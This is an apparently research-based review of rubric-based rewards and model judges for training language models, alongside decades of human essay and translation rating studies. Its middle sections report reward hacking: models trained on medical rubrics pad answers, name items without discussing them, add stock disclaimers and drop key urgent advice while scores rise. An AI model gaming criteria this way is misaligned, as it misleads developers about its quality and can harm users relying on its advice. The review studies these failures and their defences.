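Using a rubric raised the score by up to half, but rubrics written by people did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer. The one-point difference between them is probably noise, since the paper reports both 35.9% and 37.2% for what appears to be the same setup. The result weakens the case for having experts write every criterion, but expertise is still needed, since the model drew on it through the reference answers.

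Leaving out the weights, which were labels marking criteria as essential or optional, gave 38.8%, slightly better than keeping them. In a broader comparison on medicine and science, a judge that read the rubric and gave one overall mark also did better than the weighted sum. The most successful version was therefore partly holistic, since the rubric listed the criteria and the judge decided how to combine them. HealthBench itself grades with criteria, so it may favour models trained on them, but the training also helped on a multiple-choice science test.

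*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gain, although a model wrote all but one of the criteria on each list. The researchers had a large model read an instruction and several responses of varying quality, then list the ways a response could fail and weight each item from 0 to 100. That model then scored pairs of new responses on every item. A program helped score the items it could check exactly, such as a required number of commas. The researchers used the weighted averages to label one response in each pair as better and trained a smaller model on the pairs with DPO.

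Of the methods tested, only this one improved the smaller model on all five benchmarks. On one test of detailed instructions, the model's score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When the same judge rated responses without a checklist, the score fell to 76.1, so the gain came from the criteria rather than the judge's general ability. But the paper's title overstates the result. An ordinary reward model reached 83.5 on that test, and another reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

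### Models as raters

A good rubric helps only if the judge applies it correctly. On narrow medical questions, models seem to apply criteria about as well as doctors do. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgments of whether a response met a HealthBench criterion. The model scored 0.698 for matching physicians' verdicts, where 1 is perfect, and physicians scored 0.672 for matching one another's.

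Marking essays is harder because the criteria are broader. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared open models' marks with human ones. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 when it gave each essay one overall mark. When it marked several criteria separately, its best average kappa was 0.41 on one set of essays and 0.32 on another. For grammar, kappa was only 0.20, and the model marked about a point lower than people on a scale from 1 to 5.

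The holistic and analytic marks came from different essays, so the essays may explain part of the gap. The models are also much weaker than the best now available. Weighted kappa counts consistent harshness as disagreement. Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting for this harshness, and found that five human-marked essays were usually enough to detect it on grammar.

Kucia and colleagues' most awkward result for supporters of rubrics is that a full description of the standards usually led to worse agreement on the separate marks than a bare list of criteria did, although it raised kappa for the overall mark from 0.53 to 0.60. They suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another.

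High agreement with human marks on a criterion may not show that a model has judged that criterion. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English in Asia, and built reference marks from twelve consistent human raters. GPT-4.1's marks for language complexity correlated with the complexity reference at 0.85, but when it gave only an overall mark, that mark correlated with the same reference at 0.93. A model can therefore appear to mark a criterion well by repeating its overall impression of the essay.

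Bannò and colleagues devised a stricter test, in which the judge had to identify the criteria on which each writer was unusually weak or strong compared with their own average. The maximum score was 100, and guessing would score about 12. On weaknesses, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 and a single human rater 31.4. On strengths, Llama 3.1 averaged 35.6 and the human rater 34.6, although the researchers conclude that people remain better at finding strengths. Two pooled human raters beat every model on average. The human raters had some advantage because their own marks contributed to the reference used for scoring.

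### An audit of twelve judges

The most thorough study of model judges as essay raters is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026). Sunkavalli set out the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, although no outside body confirmed the date of that plan. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 practice essays, written in Portuguese, for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 American school essays. Each model marked each of its essays at least three times. Including further checks, the study made 110,571 calls to the models.

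The judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below. All twelve still had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation ignores any constant difference. On the American essays, the two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%. A range across eleven judges will naturally exceed a gap between two people, but on a fairer measure of spread the judges were still 8 to 15 times as variable as the human raters.

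Nine judges were already consistent enough with themselves after marking an essay once, and averaging more markings brought their scores no closer to the human standard. This is Roy Cox's old objection that pooling may only produce the same mark every time.

Replacing a judge with a newer version also changed how severely it marked in all five cases, by 19 to 133 points. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, enough to make an unchanged group of students appear to have declined by three quarters of a standard deviation. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same and that the shifts would therefore go unnoticed.

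Human-marked essays can correct part of the error. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After Sunkavalli adjusted its marks using 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

Constant severity should presumably do less damage in training than in an examination. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so a judge that takes twenty points off all of them leaves their relative rewards unchanged. Harshness on one criterion would not cancel out, because it changes how much that criterion counts. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found differences of this kind in *Rating the Raters*, where nine models rated hateful comments. The models ranked the comments much as people did, but were far less likely to rate a comment as dehumanising its target or calling for violence.

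The audit leaves unsettled whether model judges show a larger halo effect than human raters. Sunkavalli measured how strongly a judge's marks for separate criteria correlated after controlling for essay quality. The average correlation was 0.26 for the model judges and 0.15 for trained human raters, which narrowly met the condition set in advance for a larger halo in models. But the models' figure came from the Brazilian essays, while the human raters' figure came from the American essays.

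After a reviewer pointed this out, Sunkavalli had the judges mark the American essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one set, the median judge scored 0.19 and the two people scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the figures were 0.37, 0.53 and 0.59. The human raters' figures also rose sharply with the new calculation, so the measure is unstable. Sunkavalli regards the question as open and admits that a result against the original hypothesis might not have prompted the extra check.

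In a further test, asking about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect in six inexpensive judges. This may be relevant to training, where a judge often assesses all the criteria in one call, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

### What the rubric leaves out

People who write a rubric cannot foresee every way a response might be bad. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its responses with those of the untrained model. The three models chose the trained model's responses on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

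After training, the model's responses were about one point more complete on a seven-point scale, but almost three points less concise and nearly one point less accurate. The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things a response should contain and only 9% to avoiding faults or being correct. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that anyone can list facts to include, but a response can be misleading or long-winded in endless ways.

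Defenders reply that people can improve a rubric. The checklist researchers noticed early on that their model sometimes described a response instead of writing one, so they added an item to every checklist requiring a direct answer with no irrelevant material. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training as the model's errors appear.

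These replies assume that a person or a model can recognise the missing criterion. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written criteria about likely mistakes made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that predicting such mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. If they are right, experts' time would be better spent listing likely mistakes than listing facts to include.

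### When easy criteria pay for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. In the fever example, reply B omits the one piece of advice that could save the baby's life but recovers the lost points with two easier items. A model learns to do the same because a reminder about fluids takes no clinical reasoning.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it against two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a shorter set that physicians had agreed on, which tests whether the response makes the right decision for the user. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' agreed criteria. Clinicians wrote the detailed criteria too, so having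 experts write the criteria would not have been enough to expose the problem.

The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. If urgent care and fluids form one group in the example, B loses its credit for fluids and falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The rule also penalizes A, which gives the urgent advice but omits the fluids and now gets no credit.

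| Reward, medical training | Score on physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 |

Cutting responses by 42% barely helped, so length was not the main cause. How the marks were added up did matter, and a single overall mark did as well as the researchers' remedy. But no version recovered half of the loss, so the summing can explain only part of it. The weighted sum also lowered a comparable score in science and dialogue but raised it in writing.

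### Satisfying the wording

A model can also learn to satisfy the words of a criterion without doing what its author wanted. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a stock disclaimer that satisfies a criterion requiring the response to advise seeing a doctor. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive by editing the untrained model's medical answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

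Errors by the judge explain some of this. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and measured the share that all three leading models judged unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medical training, that share rose from 39% to 65%. Typically, the judge had accepted half of a two-part requirement, assumed something the response never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

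The usual reply is to use a stronger judge, and with one the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow. Developers can also stop training sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled responses written with the rubric in view and measured how likely the model was to write them without it. This likelihood stopped improving at about the point where real progress ended, while the weak judge's scores kept rising, so the plateau can serve as a warning sign.

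*Rubric Dropout* proposes another defence, leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its responses to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* objects that this does not fix the faults in the rubric. A stronger judge does not fix them either, since the responses that Mahmoud and colleagues' judges rejected on overall quality came from a model trained with the strong judge.

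## Do raters agree more about wholes or about parts?

Human marks set the standard for rubrics, reward models and model judges, so developers need to know whether a second person would give the same marks. Supporters of analytic scoring expect raters to agree more about parts, because the answer to a narrow question depends less on taste. Supporters of holistic scoring reply that raters can agree an essay is good while disagreeing about why.

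In most essay studies that tried both methods, the total of several separate marks was about as reliable as one overall mark, although any one of those marks alone can be much less reliable. For model output, agreement seems to depend more on what raters are asked than on how much text they judge at a time, but it falls sharply when they have to mark the exact words at fault.

### Essays marked both ways

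Candidates for the American Foreign Service once had to write an essay, and critics called the marking unreliable. In *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition*, Coward (1950) compared the existing "atomistic" method with "holistic" marking of the composition as a whole, to find out which was more reliable and whether both measured the same abilities. Later researchers have mostly asked the same two questions.

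Coffman and Kurfman (1966), in *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading*, had four readers mark answers to one essay question from a 1962 American history examination. The readers gave some answers a single score and others three separate scores. Coffman and Kurfman found no definite difference in reliability between the methods, but they did find that the four readers had different standards, which shifted from day to day. With so few readers and only one question, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in reliability.

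Several later studies used more raters or more texts. In *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, Han and Huang (2017) had ten raters at a Turkish university mark 36 essays by students of English. The raters gave each essay an overall mark out of ten and, three weeks later, separate marks for five criteria worth ten points in total. In *A Study on Rater Reliability Under Holistic and Analytic Scoring*, Lin and Xiao used a similar design with 15 raters and 300 scripts from an English placement test at a Chinese university.

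*Integrated writing scores based on holistic and multi-trait scales* (Ohta, Plakans and Gebril, 2018) studied essays in which students had to use material they had just read. *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) tested 1,365 German pupils on seven writing tasks. Seven raters gave overall marks, and seven others answered fourteen yes-or-no questions about each text.

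| Study | Raters | Texts | Overall mark | Total of separate marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffman and Kurfman | 4 | Answers to one history question | No definite difference | No definite difference |
| Schipolowski and Böhme | 7 per method | 180–210 per task, each marked twice | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Han and Huang | 10 | 36 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Lin and Xiao | 15 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Ohta and colleagues | 5 | 60 | Lower | Higher |

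The figures estimate the reliability of a single rater. In each of the three studies with figures, the two methods differ by at most 0.04. The differences between studies are much larger, with reliability ranging from about 0.4 to about 0.8, so something other than the method must affect reliability more.

The exception is the study by Ohta and colleagues, where separate marks were more reliable than one overall mark. The most reliable was the mark for how well students had used their sources, perhaps because a rater can check that against the reading material, whereas a rater who gives one overall mark has to decide how much source use should count.

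Other studies found the opposite. Han and Huang summarise two by Barkaoui. In the first, from 2007, four teachers marked 32 compositions and agreed more when they gave overall marks than when they marked aspects of the writing separately, although Barkaoui had expected the reverse. In the second, from 2008, 31 novices and 29 experienced raters marked 24 essays. The raters again agreed more on overall marks, but separate marks made individual raters more consistent with themselves, especially the novices. Separate marks also distinguished more finely between students.

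### Harsh raters and erratic raters

Studies report different levels of agreement partly because they use different coefficients. In *Using Generalizability Theory to Estimate the Reliability of Writing Scores*, Swartz, Hooper and colleagues (1999) found that reliability fell when they used fewer raters and when they assumed absolute rather than relative decisions. A relative decision ranks the candidates, so a rater who takes five marks off every essay doesn't change the result. An absolute decision compares each candidate with a fixed pass mark, so the same harshness counts as error.

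Suppose that real differences between essays have a variance of p, differences in raters' general severity a variance of s, and all other error a variance of e. With k raters, the two coefficients are

relative: p / (p + e/k)

absolute: p / (p + (s + e)/k).

Han and Huang published the absolute coefficient and Lin and Xiao the relative one, but both reported the variances, so it is possible to calculate the missing figures for a single rater:

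| Essays and method | p | s | e | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, overall mark | 1.63 | 0.67 | 1.53 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Turkish, five criteria | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.66 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Chinese, overall mark | 2.48 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Chinese, five criteria | 2.44 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In the Turkish study, scoring by criteria halved the differences in severity between raters but did not make them less erratic. Hartog and his colleagues had found the same pattern in the 1930s. The overall mark was slightly better for ranking the Turkish essays (0.52 against 0.45), though with only 36 essays the difference could be due to chance. With ten raters, the absolute coefficients were 0.88 and 0.87.

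The Chinese figures are higher partly because Lin and Xiao took thirty scripts from each of ten levels of ability, so very good and very bad scripts were as common as average ones. Raters agree more easily on the order of such a varied set. If the scripts had varied only as much as the Turkish essays, the relative coefficient for one overall mark would have been 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.60), or 0.73. That is still well above 0.52, so the Chinese raters were also more consistent. Fourteen of the fifteen were postgraduates specialising in language testing, and all had practised on ten sample scripts and compared their marks with the correct levels. Lin and Xiao conclude that one rater is enough for either method, but one rater would probably be less reliable with an ordinary group of candidates, where most scripts are near the middle.

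A second result from the Chinese study is hard to believe. The variances imply that, after allowing for rater error, the scores from the two methods correlated at only 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.98 for the Turkish study. A mismatch of scripts between the two sets of data seems more likely than Lin and Xiao's explanation, that the scoring method has a large effect. Their raters used the same five criteria in both rounds and agreed closely within each round, so a true correlation of 0.19 would mean that they agreed on one order of merit and then, about a week later, on a very different one. A mismatch would not affect the coefficients in the table, which come from each round separately.

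Researchers often cite training to explain why studies find little difference between the methods. Han and Huang suggest that training reduced the differences in their study, although each of their two sessions lasted only about 25 minutes. Schipolowski and Böhme gave each rater about 80 hours of training, and their raters hardly differed in severity. The wording of the scale matters too. Han and Huang cite a 2009 study by Knoch, in which ten experienced raters marked 100 papers and were significantly more reliable with a scale that described each level in detail.

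### What adding up the marks does

The German study is the most informative of the five because Schipolowski and Böhme published agreement on single criteria as well as on the total. These are the middle values across tasks:

| Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, five levels | 0.69 |
| Content of the whole text, four levels | 0.71 |
| Style of the whole text, four levels | 0.62 |
| Correctness of language in the whole text, four levels | 0.66 |
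| One yes-or-no criterion | 0.46 |
| Sum of all fourteen criteria | 0.73 |

The figure for one criterion is a kappa and the others are intraclass correlations, but the two are comparable for yes-or-no questions. Percent agreement would have suggested the opposite conclusion, because raters gave the same answer on 83% of the yes-or-no criteria but the same overall mark on only 57% of texts. Chance inflates the first figure, and near misses count as disagreement in the second, although raters were within one level of each other on 97% of texts.

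Agreement also varied by criterion and task, with kappa ranging from 0.15 to 0.80. Agreement about vocabulary was so low on every task that the researchers left it out of their later analyses. A narrow question can still be unclear, and two raters may find it harder to agree on whether a pupil's vocabulary has "reached" the standard than on whether the whole text is good.

The fourteen criteria become reliable when added together, for the same reason that pooling several raters works: some of the errors cancel. But the gain is smaller than the number of criteria suggests. Suppose that a share c of the variation in each mark is consistent between raters, that the consistent parts of any two criteria correlate at t, and that one rater's errors on any two criteria correlate at h. The reliability of the sum of m criteria is then

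c·T / (c·T + (1 − c)·H), where T = 1 + (m − 1)·t and H = 1 + (m − 1)·h.

If each criterion has a reliability of 0.46 (c), the sum of fourteen would have a reliability of 0.92, provided that all the criteria measured the same thing (t = 1) and their errors were independent (h = 0). If the criteria overlapped only partly (t = 0.5), the sum's reliability would be 0.86. If the errors were also weakly correlated (h = 0.1), it would drop to 0.74, about what Schipolowski and Böhme observed.

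These values of t and h are only illustrations, but one mistaken judgment could produce several wrong marks. A rater who decided that a pupil had misunderstood the task also had to fail the text on all the other content criteria. An overall impression that influenced every answer would have a similar effect.

Comparing an overall mark with an analytic total therefore doesn't quite test whether wholes or parts are easier to judge. The total sums several judgments, which gives it an advantage over a single judgment regardless of how narrow the questions are.

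### Summaries judged clause by clause

The same difficulty affects the best-known comparison on machine-written text. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how people check whether a long summary is faithful to its source. It first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that only 44 used human evaluation. Of those 44, 37 had raters judge the whole summary at once and 6 had them judge smaller units. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well the raters agreed.

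The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and the rest by models. In one condition, three raters scored each whole summary for faithfulness. In the other, three raters decided whether the source supported each clause, and the researchers took the percentage of supported clauses as the score. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the three raters' scores on a 100-point scale:

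| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Krishna and colleagues conclude that raters agree more when they judge clauses than when they judge whole summaries. But averages of many yes-or-no answers have a small spread almost automatically. If a summary had twenty clauses and each rater tossed a coin for every one, the raters' scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, well below the 18.5 points for story summaries rated as a whole. A small spread is therefore weak evidence that raters see the same faults.

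Another of the researchers' results fits this explanation. They recalculated the scores from a random sample of each rater's clauses, drawn separately for each rater. Scores differed more between raters when the samples were smaller. For the biomedical summaries, scoring the whole summary gave a smaller spread than using 30% of the clauses or fewer. Some of the extra disagreement came from giving raters different samples, but the result still suggests that much of the advantage of scoring clauses came from the number of judgments.

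Agreement on individual clauses is a fairer measure, and it was clearly above chance. Kappa was 0.74 for the stories, where all three raters agreed on 82% of clauses, and 0.53 for the biomedical articles. The paper gives no kappa for whole summaries, so it does not show whether clauses were easier to agree on. The biomedical comparison also used different raters for each method, and the overall scores for the stories came from an earlier study. Both methods ranked the human and machine writers in the same order.

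The choice of raters mattered more than any choice of method. Krishna and colleagues tested candidate raters by altering clauses in summaries and asking whether the source still supported those clauses. Workers from a general crowdsourcing site were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right about 90% of the time on the same kind of task, with a kappa of 0.71.

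### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation researchers have debated whether to rate wholes or parts for longer than chatbot developers have. When the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began in 2006, raters scored translations for accuracy and fluency. In 2008 it switched to ranking translations against each other, which took less effort and produced better agreement among raters. In 2017 it adopted Direct Assessment, in which a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100.

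The main alternative is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A trained professional marks every error in a translation, assigns it to a category such as terminology or style, and rates it major or minor. A common formula then subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to re-evaluate the output of the best systems from the 2020 conference in two language pairs. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The result made MQM a standard method, but it does not show that marking errors is better than scoring wholes, because the professionals were also more expert than the crowd workers and could see the full document.

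Published figures for rater agreement under MQM are inconsistent. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) puts agreement between Freitag and colleagues' raters at 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, and describes this as significantly better than agreement on overall scores. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.208 for what appear to be the same English–German annotations. One likely reason is that researchers must sort MQM scores into bands before calculating kappa, and the result depends on where they set the boundaries.

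*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a compromise between the two methods. Raters highlight each error, mark it as major or minor without choosing a category, and then score the translation from 0 to 100 with the highlights in view. The researchers tested this on English–German translations by twelve systems and one person. To measure agreement, they had a group of bilingual speakers and a group of translators use the new method on the same texts. For MQM, they compared ten professionals with the conference's own annotators.

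| Agreement between groups | Error Span Annotation | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Both found an error in the same segment | 67% | 40% |
| Both found a major error in the same segment | 85% | 63% |

The comparison favors dropping the categories, but it is uneven. The conference's annotators had marked about seven times as many errors per segment as the researchers' own professionals, and they had used different software. Either difference could lower the MQM figures. MQM also did better on one measure, the rank correlation between raters' marks and their own marks two months later (0.207 to 0.149), although Kocmi and colleagues write that their method did better on every measure.

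The study has no figure for agreement between raters who give only an overall score, because the researchers could not repeat that part of the conference's evaluation. For the new method, they also calculated a second score for each translation from the errors the rater had highlighted, using the usual penalties. In both groups, the rater's own overall score matched the conference's expert marks better than the calculated one, with rank correlations of 0.227 against 0.170 in the first group and 0.250 against 0.236 in the second. A rater who has just marked the errors seems to know something about their importance that a fixed penalty doesn't reflect. The formula may also count one mistake twice if it affects two words.

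### From the response to the exact words

For answers written by a language model, the best figures come from the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which two raters marked the same 300 answers. The paper reports only percent agreement, but it also gives the frequency of each kind of error in the training data. If both raters marked errors at that rate, we can estimate chance agreement and then kappa. For irrelevant text, for example, 7,379 of 15,438 sub-sentences contained an error, or 48%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.48² + 0.52², or about 0.50. Observed agreement was 0.83, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.66.

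| Question | Unit | Raters agreed | Units with an error | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is any of it irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | Sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| Does it contain a factual error? | Sentence | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Is information missing? | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

The kappas are rough estimates, not results Wu and colleagues published. The kappa for facts is the least certain, because the error rate leaves out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. Counting those sentences as free of factual error would lower the rate. If the rate were 20%, for instance, kappa would be 0.75.

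Raters agreed most about sentences, less about sub-sentences, and somewhat less still about whole answers. The type of question probably explains more of this than the size of the unit does. Raters could check facts against the passages provided, but had to decide for themselves how much background information was relevant. Wu and colleagues report that raters agreed less about which of two answers was better than about any of the three kinds of error, but they give no figure.

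At the level of exact words, agreement collapses, as it did among both Wu and colleagues' raters and CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators.

The rule for counting a match explains some of this. For example, two raters might read the false sentence "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes", followed by a correct sentence of thirteen words. One highlights the whole false sentence and the other highlights only "longer".

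| Rule for a match | Result |
|---|---|
| Same sentence contains an error | Full agreement |
| Highlights share at least one word | Full agreement |
| Highlights have the same boundaries | No agreement |
| Each word marked or unmarked by both | 61% of words, kappa 0.11 |

Raters also overlook faults. Suppose a response has ten faults, and two raters would accept all ten as faults but each notices only half of them, at random. Both will almost certainly say the response is faulty, but each will have marked only about half of the faults the other marked, even though their opinions don't differ.

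The translation study suggests that annotators leave many errors unmarked. Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators mark the same translations again after two months. Only 29% of the errors overlapped with an error that the same person had marked the other time, even when a single shared character was enough to count. The figure fell to 12% when the severity and category also had to match. People's standards can drift in two months, but probably not by that much. More likely, they noticed different errors each time. This supports CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation for their own low figures, that annotators left faults unmarked rather than disagreed about them.

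If that is right, a highlight is reasonably good evidence that something is wrong nearby, but a missing highlight is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, unless the raters were told to find every error and had enough time to do it. Combining several raters' highlights would help developers more than checking whether they match.

One study, *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, instead found higher agreement for spans than for whole segments in all four of its own sets of translations. For Russian to English, agreement was 0.88 for spans and 0.34 for segments. These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha for spans and Cohen's kappa for segments. They credit a second round of annotation for their good results. Still, agreement on spans evidently need not be low.

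### Raters in preference data

Most preference data comes from hundreds or thousands of people with different habits rather than from a few trained raters. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) examined how 1,394 people scored model responses from 0 to 100 in PRISM, a public dataset with participants from 75 countries. Some used only part of the scale, some spread their scores more widely, and some started from a higher baseline. The essay studies found similar differences between harsh and lenient examiners.

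Raj's correction fits a straight line for each rater,

score = a·R + b,

where R is the reward model's score for the response, a is how strongly the rater reacts to a difference in quality, and b is the rater's baseline. Most people rated too few responses for a dependable line of their own, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much raters really vary and V is the uncertainty of the estimate. If baselines have a variance of 100 and one rater's estimate has an uncertainty of 50, the weight is 0.67. A rater who seems to be 12 points harsher than average then counts as 8 points harsher.

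Using a separate line for each person instead of one line for everybody cut the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. Part of that gain would appear even if the reward model's scores were meaningless, because knowing a person's usual score already helps. Raters' use of the scale is therefore a source of disagreement, but far from the largest. The remaining 23-point error could come from differences in what people like, inconsistency in their ratings, or a poor reward model. The raters' age, education, politics and other characteristics explained very little. Of the six characteristics that Raj tested, only gender was clearly related to the baseline, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

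The correction did not change how often the reward model picked the response a person preferred, which stayed at 68%. A rater's severity affects both responses in a comparison equally, as it does in comparative judgement of essays, so it does not change which one the rater prefers. The same is true when a rater compares two versions of a sentence.

Asking raters to compare responses does not protect against a bias that favours one kind of response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that strain at work could cause such a bias. People who label data under pressure, or after reading distressing material, might start to reward different qualities, such as emotional reassurance. The paper reports no new data and presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. It acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes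 from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot responses.

Their argument does show why agreement can be a poor guide. Suppose that rested raters are evenly divided between a blunt response and a soothing one, but strained raters choose the soothing one 80% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, the soothing response will win 56% of comparisons, and more labels will only make that figure more precise. Two rested raters would agree half the time. Agreement rises to about 51% if each rater is strained independently, and to about 54% if a shared deadline strains them all at once. A developer who checked only agreement would conclude that the labels had improved slightly, when strain had in fact biased them.

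## Do scores for parts carry information of their own?

Essay research suggests that separate marks carry some information of their own, though much less than the number of criteria implies. Raters distinguish most clearly between correct language and everything else. Two raters can agree on every mark without having judged the criteria. If both like an essay and let that impression decide their marks for ideas, organisation and spelling, they will agree on all three, but the examiner will learn only that they liked the essay.

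### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. In a 1915 study, ratings of the same men for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were very highly and very evenly correlated. The evenness was suspicious because some of these qualities should be more closely related than others. Thorndike's explanation, quoted by Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, was that raters thought of a man as generally rather good or rather inferior and tended "to color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling".

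Later psychologists proposed two other causes. A striking feature may influence the marks given for other features, or the rater may be unable to tell the criteria apart, perhaps because their descriptions are unclear.

Marks can also correlate because the qualities themselves are correlated. People who organise an essay well often have better ideas too. Solomonson and Lance (1997) call this true halo in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error in performance*. They distinguish it from the error that raters introduce, which other researchers call illusory halo.

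A small amount of illusory halo can strongly affect correlations. Suppose the quality of ideas and the quality of organisation correlate at 0.50, and a rater moves each mark halfway towards the average of the two. An essay that deserves 8 for ideas and 4 for organisation has an average of 6, so it gets 7 and 5. The total is still 12, but the difference has halved from 4 to 2.

If each quality has a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 2 × (1 + 0.50), or 3, and their difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.50), or 1. Halving every difference cuts its variance to 0.25. For two marks with equal variances, the correlation is

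(variance of total − variance of difference) / (variance of total + variance of difference).

This was (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.50, and is now (3 − 0.25) / (3 + 0.25), or about 0.85.

This kind of halo doesn't harm an examiner who only adds up the marks, because every total stays the same. But it halves the differences between each pupil's marks, which a teacher needs to identify strengths and weaknesses. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, Kim draws the same distinction between ranking writers and giving them feedback.

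The examiner sees only the 0.85, which could equally come from accurate marks for two qualities that really correlate at 0.85. In an experiment, *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the qualities correlated. Only extreme differences in those correlations reliably changed the correlations between the ratings. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, thought the two kinds of halo were so hard to separate that they proposed a moratorium on halo measures in applied research. This work mostly concerned ratings of people, but the problem is the same for essays.

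### One rater for each criterion

One way to separate the two kinds is to compare raters who give several marks with raters who give only one. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, did this with 2,000 essays by American seventh-graders. Each of four groups of 40 raters marked a different criterion: development of ideas, organisation, voice or conventions (spelling, punctuation and grammar). A fifth group marked all four. Two raters from each group marked each essay on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers added the two marks together.

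| Criteria compared | Correlation, different raters | Correlation, same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The average correlation between criteria was 0.54 when different people marked each criterion and 0.67 when the same people marked them all. In the group that marked everything, marks for development and organisation had a correlation of 0.73, higher than the 0.65 between that group's marks for organisation and the specialists' marks for organisation. The researchers did not assign raters to groups at random, but the groups had similar rates of agreement, so a halo effect is the most likely explanation.

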